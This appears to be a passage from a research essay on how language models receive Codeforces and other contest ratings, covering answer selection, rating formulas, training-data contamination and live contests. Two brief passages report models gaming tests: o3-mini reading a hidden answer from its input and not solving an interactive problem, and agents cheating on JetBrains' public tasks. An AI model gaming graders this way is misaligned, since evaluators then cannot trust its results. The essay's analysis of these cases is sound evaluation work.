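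This gap is weak evidence of a difference in general ability, since Stockfish can't write a sentence or a StarCraft program. Chess ratings can mislead even when all the players are language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, is far less capable than o3 or GPT-5.4 at most other work. Yet it has a Lichess-anchored rating of 1643 without any reasoning, compared with 1334 for o3 and 1148 for GPT-5.4 at high effort. In Game Arena chess, GPT-6 Astra is 460 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, although the two tied at writing StarCraft programs.

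Combining games gives a steadier ranking. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the overall ratings ten times, leaving out a different game each time, and the same four models always took the top four places.

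## How a model gets a Codeforces rating, and why its ratings disagree

People get Codeforces ratings by entering contests, but a language model usually gets one from a simulation. The developer gives the model the problems from a past contest, works out where its answers would have placed among the contestants, and converts that place into a rating. There are no agreed rules for doing this, and two careful estimates for the same model can differ by hundreds of points.

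### OpenAI's 2724 for o3

In February 2025 OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2724 for an early version of o3. OpenAI estimated that this put the model among the site's top 200 active competitors. Earlier OpenAI models had ratings of 808 (GPT-4o), 1258 (o1-preview) and 1673 (o1). *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how OpenAI calculated these ratings.

Codeforces holds separate contests for people at different levels: Division 1 for those rated 1900 or higher, Division 2 for those below 1900, and Divisions 3 and 4 for those rated up to 1600 and 1400. Some contests are open to everyone. OpenAI had been checking o3's progress mainly on Division 2 problems. When those results became very strong, it built a harder test from 12 Division 1 and open contests held between December 2023 and August 2024. These contests took place after o3's training data ended,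 and OpenAI also searched for signs that the model had seen the problems. It left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade.

o3 wrote 1,162 answers to each problem. A learned scoring function ranked them, and OpenAI allowed ten submissions against the full set of tests. If any of the ten passed, the problem counted as solved. By this standard o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, 62 of them with its first submission.

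Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions and deducts some for failed attempts, so scoring o3 also required solving times. Unlike a person, a model can work on every problem at once, so OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. The sum of these scores determined o3's place in each contest's standings.

Finally, OpenAI turned the 12 places into one rating. Like Codeforces, it treated each place as wins and losses against the other entrants, and it then chose the rating that made those results most likely under the Elo formula. It weighted the contests so that those with more entrants would not count for more. For a single contest, this method picks the rating at which the expected number of people ahead equals the actual number. OpenAI checked that the same calculation recovered the known ratings of human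 competitors.

### Which choices helped o3

Choosing from so many answers helped o3 the most. OpenAI published the result for every problem, so we can work out how o3 would have done with less help. A single answer picked at random would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems on average, and ten random answers would have solved about 62. Choosing with the scorer raised this to 73. In the Good Bye 2023 contest, only 6 of o3's 1,162 answers to one problem were correct, and the scorer ranked one of them first. A human competitor can't write a thousand programs and submit the most promising.

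Submitting against the full tests also helped o3. During a contest, people see only the results of preliminary tests, so they can't fix a program that passes those but later fails the full tests. When one of o3's programs failed the full tests, o3 could submit its next answer. OpenAI argues that this made little difference, because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually thorough and o3 seldom needed many attempts. The results support this, since o3 made 24 failed submissions on the 73 problems it solved, eight of them on one problem. Leaving out the contest with the interactive problem may also have helped a little, since models have done poorly on such problems in other tests.

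The borrowed solving times lowered o3's rating. OpenAI calculated that o3 would have rated higher at its real speed, given enough processors working in parallel. Using the median time probably hurts o3 most on the easy problems, because nearly everyone solves them, many of them slowly, and a person rated 2700 would finish well before the median. On the hardest problems, the median comes only from strong competitors.

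### One trained model, three ratings

OpenAI had already shown how much such choices matter with o1-ioi, a single trained model that received three Codeforces ratings. o1-ioi is a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

| How OpenAI chose o1-ioi's submissions | Rating |
|---|---|
| No special selection | 1807 |
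| Rejecting answers that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| Full selection strategy | 2214 |

The public tests are the few sample cases printed with each problem. Any human competitor would run them as a precaution, and running them added 285 points to the model's rating. The full strategy added another 122. In the version used for the olympiad, the model wrote programs that generated random test inputs and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. OpenAI ran every candidate answer on the inputs and grouped answers that produced identical outputs. It scored each group using a learned scoring function and the errors its answers made, then submitted answers from the best groups.

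By the Elo formula, o1-ioi with full selection should finish ahead of o1-ioi without it about 91% of the time.

Selection had a similar effect at the olympiad itself, where o1-ioi competed under the human contestants' limits of 50 submissions per problem and ten hours in total. It scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed the same model 10,000 submissions per problem, its score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

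o3 scored 396 on the same olympiad's problems with 50 submissions. OpenAI instead concluded from this comparison that o3 no longer needed test strategies designed by people, because it had learned to write simple, slow programs and use them to check its faster ones. That fairly describes how o3 works, but its Codeforces rating of 2724 still depended on a scorer choosing from 1,162 answers, so the rating doesn't measure what a user gets by asking o3 once.

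### Rating by place and rating by difficulty

CodeElo, a benchmark from January 2025, also rates models by their place in past contests. It submits a model's programs to Codeforces's judge, with up to eight attempts per problem, and inserts the model into the human standings. For each contest, it uses Codeforces's formula to find the rating whose expected place matches the model's actual place, then averages these ratings across contests. OpenAI calculates the rating for a single contest in essentially the same way, but it combines contests differently and, much more importantly, chooses the answers to submit differently.

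*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that rates a model by which problems it solves instead of its place in a contest. After each contest, Codeforces gives every problem a difficulty rating, d, defined so that a person with rating d has a 50% chance of solving it. The method treats each problem as an opponent with rating d, so the Elo formula gives the chance that a model rated r will solve it. The researchers record which problems the model solves and find the value of r that best fits the results. They also assume beforehand that ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, which keeps the estimate finite if a model solves every problem or none. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* still rated models by problem difficulty in November 2026.

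An advantage of this method is that nobody has to invent a solving time for the model. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimate that assuming unlimited typing speed alone adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. However, difficulty ratings come from people competing under time limits, some of whom failed a hard problem only because they ran out of time. A model that gets each problem separately doesn't face this pressure, so the method still favours it to some extent.

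The researchers also argue that the method rewards a model for solving harder problems, even if it solves no more of them. But if two models face the same problems, their ratings depend only on how many each solves, because the best-fitting r is roughly the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. In the published results, DeepSeek V3 0324 did as well as GPT-4.1 mini on hard and medium problems and better on easy ones, yet its rating is 22 points lower, so the ratings and the solve rates must come from different sets of problems.

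### Why o4-mini got 2116 and not 2719

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem and no tools. They collected problems while the contests were still running, before any solutions appeared online. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, received a rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. It solved 83% of problems with difficulty up to 2000, 54% of those between 2000 and 3000, and none above 3000. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini when it had multiple attempts and a terminal for running code.

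To see where the 600-point difference came from, the researchers gave o4-mini more attempts. At the medium reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They attributed the remaining gap of almost 400 points largely to tools. With a terminal, a model can catch compilation errors, run the sample cases, and compare its program with a slow but reliable one on thousands of small inputs. Without a terminal, o4-mini at the high setting made unusually many compilation errors, perhaps because it had learned in training to rely on the compiler to catch them.

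Tools surely explain part of the 400-point gap, but they probably add less than that, because the gap compares the medium setting with OpenAI's best figure. Even with one attempt, the high setting was 323 points ahead of medium. The researchers tried the high setting with at most three attempts because each pass over the problems cost about $200.

OpenAI's results for o3 also point to answer selection as a cause. Applying the difficulty formula to its 102 problems, without the assumed distribution of ratings, gives the following.

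| o3's submissions | Problems solved | Rating by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 46 | about 2110 |
| Ten random answers | 62 | about 2530 |
| Ten answers chosen by the scorer from 1,162 | 73 | about 2830 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 70 points. o3 could run code in all three cases, so the 720-point range comes from the number of answers and how OpenAI chose them. The scorer alone added 300 points to what ten random answers would have achieved. If OpenAI rated o4-mini the same way, selection could account for most of the gap that the researchers attributed to tools.

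The same table helps explain the zero on hard problems. o3 solved 3 of the 22 problems with difficulty above 3000, but only about 1% of its individual answers to them were correct. Had OpenAI tested o3 with one attempt per problem, it would most likely have solved none of them, as o4-mini did.

Later models have passed these figures under the stricter rules. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. A model rated 2887 should, by the formula, solve about one in seven problems of difficulty 3200, so the old finding that models cannot solve hard problems no longer holds.

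### Strong on some problems, weak on others

A single Codeforces rating works well for people partly because their skill is fairly even across problem types. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues had international olympiad medallists label each problem by the techniques it needs, then calculated a separate rating for each type. Human ratings were similar across types, while models' ratings varied much more.

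Most models did well on problems that can be solved by step-by-step derivation or with a standard technique, such as a segment tree (a way of storing a list so that a program can quickly answer questions about any stretch of it). They did badly when the solution depended on noticing something simple that no textbook lists. Most rated below 1500 on such problems, which include game theory and greedy algorithms. Even o4-mini at the high setting fell to about 1500 on interactive problems.

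Raw solve rates can hide this pattern. o4-mini solved 75% of the problems that use two pointers, a basic technique for scanning a list, but 37% of those that use segment trees. The segment-tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two-pointer problems. Once difficulty is taken into account, o4-mini did better on segment trees, with a rating of 2495, than on two pointers, where its rating was 1923.

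In OpenAI's own data, o3 solved a problem rated 2900 in 59% of its attempts but a problem rated 1700 in less than 1%. Under the rating formula, a person who solves the higher-rated problem about half the time should solve the lower-rated one 999 times in 1,000. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a small open model from NVIDIA, describes a similar weakness on interactive problems and on problems that require constructing an example or testing a guess.

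The choice of contests can therefore move a model's rating even if their average difficulty stays the same. A round with several data-structure problems will raise a model's rating, and one full of puzzles will lower it. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over a few recent rounds, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 600 points to about 1400. They suggest that problem-setters may have begun choosing problems that current models can't solve, to discourage cheating, or that contest styles had changed for other reasons. Leaked problems may also have raised the earlier ratings.

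Some answers to difficult interactive problems were not attempts at a solution. In one problem, the program was supposed to discover a hidden expression by querying the judge. o3-mini instead wrote a program that looked for the expression in its input, where Codeforces supplies it when users test each other's programs. This would fail in a real contest but might work in a simulated one with a poorly written grader. Anyone who simulates contests has to rule this out.

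### How far one rating can swing

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rating based on contest place changes when the tester varies one choice at a time. They tested DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. (The two Zhengs lead different teams.)

The researchers began with 79 contests from February to September 2025. Codeforces doesn't publish its full tests, so they had language models write difficult inputs and used official solutions to find the correct outputs. Many problems accept more than one correct answer, so a model wrote programs to check answers to those. The researchers dropped problems they couldn't check reliably and kept the 37 contests that remained complete, with 260 problems and 13,691 tests. They acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases, which would let some wrong programs pass and make ratings too high.

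The three experiments used eight of these contests, two from each division.

#### The order of submissions

The order in which a tester submits a model's answers can change where the model finishes. If a model writes three answers to a problem and only one is correct, submitting that one last means the model is penalized for two failures it would have avoided had the correct answer gone first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared the best and worst orders and found a difference of up to 394 points, for Qwen3 in a Division 2 contest. The largest differences for the other models were 236 points for DeepSeek v3.1, 284 for MiniMax-M2 and 320 for o4-mini.

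These are extremes. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was only 17 points with three answers per problem, though it grew to 70 with nine. The problem is also easy to avoid, because a tester can average over all orders instead of picking one. If k of N answers are correct, a random order has on average (N − k)/(k + 1) failures before the first success. With one correct answer out of three, the average is one failure, compared with none in the best case and two in the worst. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses expected penalties of this kind, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large open model, averages the rating over all submission orders.

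#### The division

The choice of division made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 and Kimi K2 both received their lowest ratings in Division 4, which has the easiest contests. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 averaged 2389 in Division 1 and 1501 in Division 4.

A contest against weak opponents cannot show how high a strong model's rating should be. Suppose a contest has 1,000 human entrants, all rated 1200. Under the equation that Zheng, Dong and colleagues use, a model that comes first gets a rating of 2400. A model whose true rating is 3400 would almost always come first, and it would also get 2400. Finishing second lowers the rating to about 2280, and finishing tenth lowers it to about 2000. Many people at the top of an easy contest solve every problem, so their places depend mostly on speed and penalties. A strong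 model can therefore lose hundreds of rating points because of one careless submission, even if it solves every problem.

Judging by the published figures, some models seem to have hit such a ceiling. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged exactly 1500.5 in Division 4, although they were 334 points apart in Division 1. That would be an odd coincidence unless they placed equally in both contests, as they would if both solved every problem.

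In a very strong field, one solved problem can also change a low-placed model's rating a lot. Among 1,000 people rated 2100, a model in 999th place gets a rating of about 900. If solving one problem would move it to the middle of the standings, its rating would rise by about 1,200 points. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

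The division averages also rest on only two contests each. MiniMax-M2 averaged 2054 in Division 1 with a standard deviation of 1,352, so its two scores were about 3010 (grandmaster level) and 1098 (beginner level), and the average describes neither. The study shows convincingly that a rating from two contests is almost useless, but it can't show how far apart the divisions would be if each average came from 20 contests.

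Rating by difficulty gives the opposite pattern, so whether an easy contest raises or lowers a model's rating depends on the formula. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that ten models averaged 1422 in Division 4, 1146 in Division 2 and 1174 in Division 1. They explain that easy contests contain more standard problems, which suit models. This method also doesn't rank models against human contestants, so solving the easy problems counts fully in a model's favour.

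#### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran each model three times on the eight contests. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 1365 in the first run and 1580 in the third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948.

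Much of this instability probably comes from the extreme contests. A jump of 1,348 points in one contest moves an eight-contest average by 169 points, so a single Division 1 problem could explain most of the change in DeepSeek v3.1's rating. Using more contests would reduce the effect, and so would leaving out those that are far too hard or too easy for the model. For comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron rating used 40 contests from Divisions 1 and 2.

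### The two ratings of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has two official Codeforces ratings, 2029 and 1530. Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe 1530 as a revision of 2029, and cite the difference as an example of what happens when developers omit details of their tests.

The two ratings come from different contests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the first used ten Division 2 contests, with test cases written by experts. The second appears in the model card for an updated version, R1-0528. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, which reproduces the card, labels the rating "Codeforces-Div1". DeepSeek had switched to harder contests with stronger entrants, so the lower second rating doesn't mean the first was a mistake.

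A different limit on answer length is unlikely to explain the drop. The original test allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, and NVIDIA says the later one allowed about twice as many, which should have raised the rating. The change of division is the most obvious cause, but it is uncertain how much difference it made. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues gave R1 one attempt per problem and rated it by problem difficulty. Their method gave it an overall rating of 1442, with 1191 in Division 2 and a slightly higher 1319 in Division 1, the harder division.

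Mixing the original R1's two official ratings can reverse a conclusion. The updated R1-0528 is rated 1930 on the Division 1 test, 400 points higher than the original on the same test. Comparing 1930 with the original's other rating, 2029, would suggest that the update made the model about 100 points worse.

### What to publish with a rating

Developers still use quite different rules. According to a Codeforces forum post by dhuamanilu (2026), Google announced Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, in February 2026 with a Codeforces rating of 3455, achieved without tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) specifies one attempt at each of 222 problems from April to October 2025. The evaluation includes only problems with a difficulty above 1500, and uses difficulties from another site, clist.by, instead of Codeforces.

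| Model | Problems | Answers submitted for each |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12 contests, Division 1 or open to all | Up to 10, chosen by a scorer from 1,162 |
| o4-mini, high setting | LiveCodeBench Pro | 1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 40 contests, Divisions 1 and 2 | Up to 8, with expected penalties |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14 contests, Division 1 | 10 drawn from 32, averaged over all orders |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 222 problems above 1500 | 1 |

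Allowing only one attempt is stricter than OpenAI's method, but leaving out easy problems is more lenient. A player rated 3455 should fail a problem of difficulty 1500 only about once in 77,000 tries, but o3's results show that strong models do fail some easy problems. In the difficulty formula, each of those failures would lower the rating as much as a failure on a hard problem. Google DeepMind's document gives no formula for turning solved problems into a rating, so it is hard to judge how much the exclusion matters.

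To make two ratings comparable, developers would have to publish at least the following:

- the contests, with their dates and divisions, and any problems left out
- how many answers the model wrote, how many it submitted and what chose between them
- the tools, reasoning setting and token limit
- whether the tests were Codeforces's own, and whether the model saw any results before submitting again
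- the rules for solving times and failed attempts
- the formula for the rating, including how it combines contests
- the number of runs and the spread between them

*Solvita* (2026), a paper on a system that coordinates several AI agents to solve programming problems, comes close to this. It gives its settings and equations in an appendix and cautions that the result is not an official account rating. Zheng, Dong and colleagues recommend a shared procedure with fixed contests, a fixed submission order and several runs. That would be better still, though a fixed set of contests becomes less useful as its problems enter training data.

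Results for every problem, which OpenAI published for o3, are the most useful thing a developer can publish. OpenAI's table gives each problem's difficulty, the number of correct answers out of 1,162 and the number of failed submissions. Readers who think ten attempts are too many, or who want a separate rating for the hardest problems, can use the table to calculate their own.

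## Contest problems in the training data

Contamination, when a model has trained on the problems it is tested on, inflates a simulated contest rating because the human entrants had to solve those problems from scratch. It is hard to avoid with Codeforces problems. After a contest, anyone can read the competitors' programs and many of the test cases. The problem-setters usually post an editorial explaining the intended solution, and users copy problems and answers to GitHub. Much of this ends up in the web text that developers train on, and developers also collect it deliberately. The dataset behind *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) combined two earlier collections with material scraped from Codeforces. For *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), an automated system gathered 22,000 problems, many with reference solutions,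 from online platforms and two decades of competitions. The researchers then removed the problems they planned to test on. Training on old contests, as people also do, is fine as long as the test uses different ones.

*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) gives some idea of how much remembering an editorial could help a model. When researchers gave 19 models the official editorials for 83 problems, the models solved many more of the problems and placed much higher. They still failed often because their programs were wrong or too slow. A model that remembered a working program would not have to write one from the editorial.

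### GPT-4 and September 2021

GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. In March 2023 Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, reported that it had solved all ten of a set of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard for GPT-4, a split that extreme would occur about once in 185,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The recent problems might have been harder, however.

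In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test that doesn't depend on old and new problems being equally hard. They took 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. Then they checked whether GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions, after allowing for difficulty.

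For problems published before the training cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of times a problem was mentioned went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. For problems published after the cutoff, the estimated effect was zero, plus or minus about 1.4%. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, the corresponding increase in odds before the cutoff was 47.8%, and GPT-4 solved none of the puzzles published after it.

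The change at the cutoff is good evidence of contamination, since a problem's popularity should otherwise help equally before and after it. But the Codeforces effect is small. If the logarithm is the natural one, a problem with 100 times as many mentions had only about 22% higher odds of being solved. GPT-4 also did worse on harder problems in both periods, so it wasn't just reciting answers. A more direct test of memory, which asked for a problem's title from its number, showed no link with GitHub mentions.

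### AlphaCode 2 and a problem rated 3200

In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, a system for contest programming, and highlighted its solution to a problem rated 3200. Horace He found the developers' Codeforces accounts, reconstructed the evaluation from their submissions, and estimated the system's rating at about 1650. The next hardest problems it had solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700. By the rating formula, a player rated 1650 should solve a problem rated 3200 about once in 7,500 tries, so he suspected a leak.

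Rémi Leblond, who had worked on AlphaCode 2, replied that the developers had searched the training data for the problem, its solutions and its editorial and found none of them. The model could not reproduce the problem or the editorial. The data for the later stage of training ended well before the contest. Leblond's best argument was that AlphaCode 2's success rate per attempt on this problem was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems it had trained on. It solved the problem by generating a great many programs and filtering them.

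This reply makes an exact copy unlikely. The 1-in-7,500 figure is also a weak argument for a leak, because models' abilities are so uneven. For example, o3 later solved a problem rated 2900 far more reliably than one rated 1700. But Leblond also said the developers had found related material online, including on the interview-practice site LeetCode, though they couldn't link it directly to the problem. It is harder to say whether that counts as contamination, and outsiders couldn't check the training data themselves.

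### Newer models

Some later tests show the same drop at the cutoff. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the older problems in Java but only 32.8% of the newer ones, and its success rate in Scala dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. It stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. The researchers see this pattern as a sign of contamination. They may be right, but the OCaml and Haskell rates were already low, so they had little room to fall.

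The usual objection is that later contests are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) addresses this with control models whose training data ends after the last problem in the test. These models could have seen every problem, so any drop in their scores should come from difficulty alone. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems from before its cutoff and 35% of those after it, while the controls solve 60% and 52% of the same two sets. The model's score drops by 15 points and the controls' by 8, so the method attributes the other 7 points to contamination. This assumes that harder problems lower every model's score by the same number of points, and that the controls have memorized old and recent problems equally well. The second assumption is doubtful because older problems have had longer to spread across the web.

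*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tested two models with the same stated cutoff of January 2025 by measuring how far their scores fell on problems the researchers had processed for their benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell sharply on problems from the months before January 2025 and not at all on later ones. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell on both, so the stated cutoff evidently meant different things for the two models.

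*InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or three open models. But its test could easily miss one, because it plots a model's average score on all problems from a given year onwards, then moves the starting year forward. If a model solved 60% of the problems from each year up to 2024 and 40% of those from 2025, its averages for starting years 2019 to 2025 would be 57%, 57%, 56%, 55%, 53%, 50% and 40%. The 20-point drop would look like a gradual decline followed by a 10-point drop. The result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but is only weak evidence against a moderate one.

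### Public and private tasks

Another comparison uses unpublished code. In November 2026, JetBrains, which created the Kotlin programming language, released a new test of AI coding agents. According to JetBrains' *The Kotlin Benchmark*, 70 of the 100 tasks come from public GitHub projects and 30 from the company's private code. Each agent tried every task three times. Agents had cheated on public tasks in early trials, so JetBrains cut off their internet access for those tasks and hid each project's history.

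The JetBrains (2026) leaderboard lists only combined scores. The separate results come from *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, and fit the combined scores exactly. For the last two models in the table, the public score is calculated from the combined and private scores. The last column uses the Elo formula to express how much harder the private tasks were for each model.

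| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Extra difficulty of private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.2% | 44.4% | 357 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | 53.3% | 275 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.4% | 58.9% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.8% | 60.0% | 28 points |

The figures in the last column range from 28 to 357. They should be about the same for every model if the private tasks were only harder, so the spread suggests that some models knew the public projects from training. Some models may instead be worse at server software, which is the subject of all the private tasks but only 20 of the 70 public ones. Comparing results on the private tasks with results on those 20 would help to settle this. With only 30 private tasks, the order of the four models on them could be luck, but Fable's 42-point drop is too large for that. Antipov reports that JetBrains plans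 to check whether models reproduced fixes they had memorised.

These tasks are repairs to existing software, so the figures don't apply to contest ratings. But if contamination is the cause, it can change the ranking of the leading models as well as raise their scores.

### What each defence misses

Date filters are the most common defence. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) records the contest date of every problem, so a tester can use only problems released after a model's training cutoff. This depends on knowing the cutoff, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. When developers do state one, it may cover only the first stage of training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's data for that stage ends in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026.

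*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) concludes that a test is safe from contamination only if it was published after the model's release. The paper's own result fails this strict standard, because the physics exam dates from July 2025 and the model, despite a stated cutoff of January 2025, was released in February 2026. Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 fails it too, since the problems behind the rating are older than the model. The model may not have seen those problems, but the dates can't rule it out.

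Clean periods are also getting short. Anthropic's current models have training data up to June 2026, which leaves a few months of later contests. o3's rating by difficulty had a standard error of about 70 points with 102 problems, and it would be about 140 with a quarter as many. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the date of each contest so that others can filter by it, but its 456 problems end in May 2025, so a filter for the newest models would remove them all.

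Similarity searches, such as the one OpenAI ran for o3, look for test problems in the training data. Most look for matching strings of text, so they miss a problem retold with a different story. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning through the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. By that definition, 76% of their Codeforces test problems had at least one duplicate. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the standard filters together removed 11%.

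The researchers call 76% a lower bound, because they checked only the 100 closest matches for each problem in each training dataset. The figure could also be too high, because a language model judged the matches and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a check against human labels. With 100 or more candidates per problem, that error rate alone would give nearly every problem a false duplicate. A stronger model therefore reviewed the accepted pairs, and the 76% depends heavily on the accuracy of that review.

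New problems can also resemble old ones. *CPRet* (2025) found that models do better on LiveCodeBench problems that closely match earlier ones, and that these problems are less useful for distinguishing between models. A date filter can't detect this similarity, and newly written problems can have it too if their writers reuse familiar ideas. Writing new problems is also expensive, and *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) points out that they can leak once released.

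It is debatable whether training on similar problems should count as contamination, since human contestants also practise on hundreds of them. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning benchmark, and scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. They didn't test Codeforces, but if the same holds there, the gain would carry over to future contests and the rating would correctly predict performance in them. The rating would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of ability on unfamiliar work. Training on an exact copy of a contest problem is different, because remembering its answer doesn't help in the next contest.

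Rewriting the statements of old problems is the easiest defence against contamination and probably the weakest. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tried this with multiple-choice questions. Models that had trained on the questions kept most of their advantage after light edits, while heavier edits changed what the questions tested.

Old problems can still show what a model cannot do, because failing a problem it may already have seen is, if anything, stronger evidence of a weakness than failing a new one. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) knowingly used problems from before its models' training cutoffs.

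### What contamination does to a trend

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, with true ratings of 1600, 1800, 2000 and 2200, and rates each by the problems it solves. Each model has memorized a share s of the test problems and solves all of those. On the rest, its odds of success are o, which the Elo formula gives from its true rating. Its overall odds are then (o + s)/(1 − s), and converting these back to a rating gives the one the developer would report.

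Every problem in a fixed set has a difficulty of 2000, while for a renewed set the developer picks new problems each year to match the model's level.

| Year | Renewed set, none remembered | Renewed set, 20% remembered | Fixed set, 20% remembered | Fixed set, 0%, 20%, 40%, then 60% remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1600 | 1670 | 1830 | 1600 |
| 2 | 1800 | 1870 | 1924 | 1924 |
| 3 | 2000 | 2070 | 2070 | 2147 |
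| 4 | 2200 | 2270 | 2249 | 2389 |
| Average gain per year | 200 | 200 | 140 | 263 |

If the problem set is renewed and always leaks to the same extent, every rating is 70 points too high, but the slope of the trend is correct. If a fixed set leaks equally to all models, progress looks slower than it is, because the leak helps weak models more than strong ones, which would have solved most of the leaked problems anyway. If later models have memorized more of a fixed set than earlier ones did, the slope is too steep. This is the most likely case for a popular benchmark, because copies and discussions of its problems accumulate over time.

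Switching problem sets partway through causes a different error. If the developer in the last column moved to new problems in the fourth year, the reported rating would go from 2147 to 2200. A 200-point gain would look like a 53-point gain, and readers might conclude that progress had stalled.

Renewing the problem set can make its difficulty scale inconsistent, because each new problem's difficulty is based on the results of the people who entered that contest, and the mix of entrants can change.

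Errors of this size matter for forecasts but can't explain the whole rise in rating from 808 for GPT-4o to 2724 for o3. A model with GPT-4o's ability could match o3 only by remembering most of the problems o3 solved, and those problems came from contests held after o3's training data ended.

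## Live contests of 2025 and 2026 and the changing human pool

A system that enters a contest live can't have trained on the problems, because nobody has published them yet. Several developers entered their systems in live contests in 2025 and 2026. At first the systems narrowly lost to the best human programmers, but within about a year they beat all of them.

### From second place to first

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites top programmers from around the world to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals. In the heuristic division, contestants all write a program for one problem with no known best answer, and the highest score wins. In the algorithm division, they solve several problems that have exact answers.

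In July 2025 an OpenAI model competed against 12 people in the heuristic final. The contest lasted ten hours, and entrants could submit as often as they liked, with at least five minutes between submissions, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) won with 1.81 trillion points to OpenAI's 1.65 trillion. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the margin as 9.5%. The points are specific to this problem, so the margin can't be converted into a rating gap. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the model worked without human help and that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not say which model it was. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm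 division.

That summer an OpenAI system also competed in the online AI track of the informatics olympiad, with the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that only five of the 330 human contestants beat it.

The final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) followed in September. Each of the 139 university teams had three people, one computer and five hours for 12 problems. The best team solved 11, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run code but had no internet access.

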